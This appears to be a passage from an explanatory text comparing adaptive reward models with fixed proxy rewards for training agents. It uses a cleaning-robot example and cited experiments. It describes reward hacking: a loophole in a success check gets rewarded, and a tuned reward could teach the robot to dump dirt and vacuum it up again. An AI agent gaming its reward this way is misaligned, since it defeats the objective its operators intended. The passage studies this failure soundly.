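Ordinary training with a fixed reward model accounts for most of the improvement in every column. Updating the reward model added between 0.2 and 4.5 percentage points, and adapting the tasks added another 1.3 to 4.6. The smallest gain, 0.2 points, is less than one task out of the 139 in that test. In the games, the share of steps the reward model judged correctly rose from 47.0% to 56.4%, but it still misjudged many steps.

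All of this relied on checking whether each attempt had succeeded. If that check has a loophole, an attempt that exploits it counts as a success, and the reward model learns to give high scores to the steps that led there. A fixed reward model might have continued to give those steps low scores.

### Adaptive rewards compared with fixed proxies

None of these experiments compared an adaptive reward with a set of fixed, inconsistent proxies, so the two can only be compared indirectly. An adaptive reward requires more information about the true objective than fixed proxies do. Zheng and colleagues' program used the task reward from every episode of many lifetimes. If the company's inspector checks the floors once a week, collecting 1,000 scores for a single lifetime would take about 19 years. Training with fixed proxies requires no such scores, although the company would need some to find out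 which proxies to trust.

How fast each approach reacts depends on the kind of change. A tuned reward can prepare the agent for changes like those it was tuned on, which fixed proxies can't do. For an unforeseen change, a fixed set may react faster. When tenants start to want quiet mornings, a complaint signal rises the same day, and nobody has to change the reward formula. Bailey's populations took thousands of seconds to change their weights, and some died out before they could. But if none of the fixed proxies registers the change, the robot will never respond, whereas an adaptive reward eventually might.

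The risk that an adaptive reward will drift from the true objective depends on what is used to correct it. Zheng and colleagues and Ziki used the task reward, Bailey used survival, and Wang and colleagues used a success check. If the company used its dust reading to correct the reward, a tuning program would search for whatever reward made the robot collect the most dust. Because the bin can tip over, the program could choose a reward that teaches the robot to dump dirt and vacuum it up again. A fixed dust proxy contains the same error, but the robot has to find the trick by itself.

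The company can limit drift by restricting what may change. Ziki's network could set the weight on curiosity only between 0 and 1, so it could never remove the task reward or reverse its sign. A reward network like Zheng and colleagues' has no such limit, so it can produce more useful rewards but also more harmful ones. Fixed proxies are also easier to inspect. An engineer who finds the robot behaving oddly can read three formulas and look for the mistake. If the reward comes from a network that takes in the robot's whole history, she may first have to reconstruct what it was rewarding at the time.
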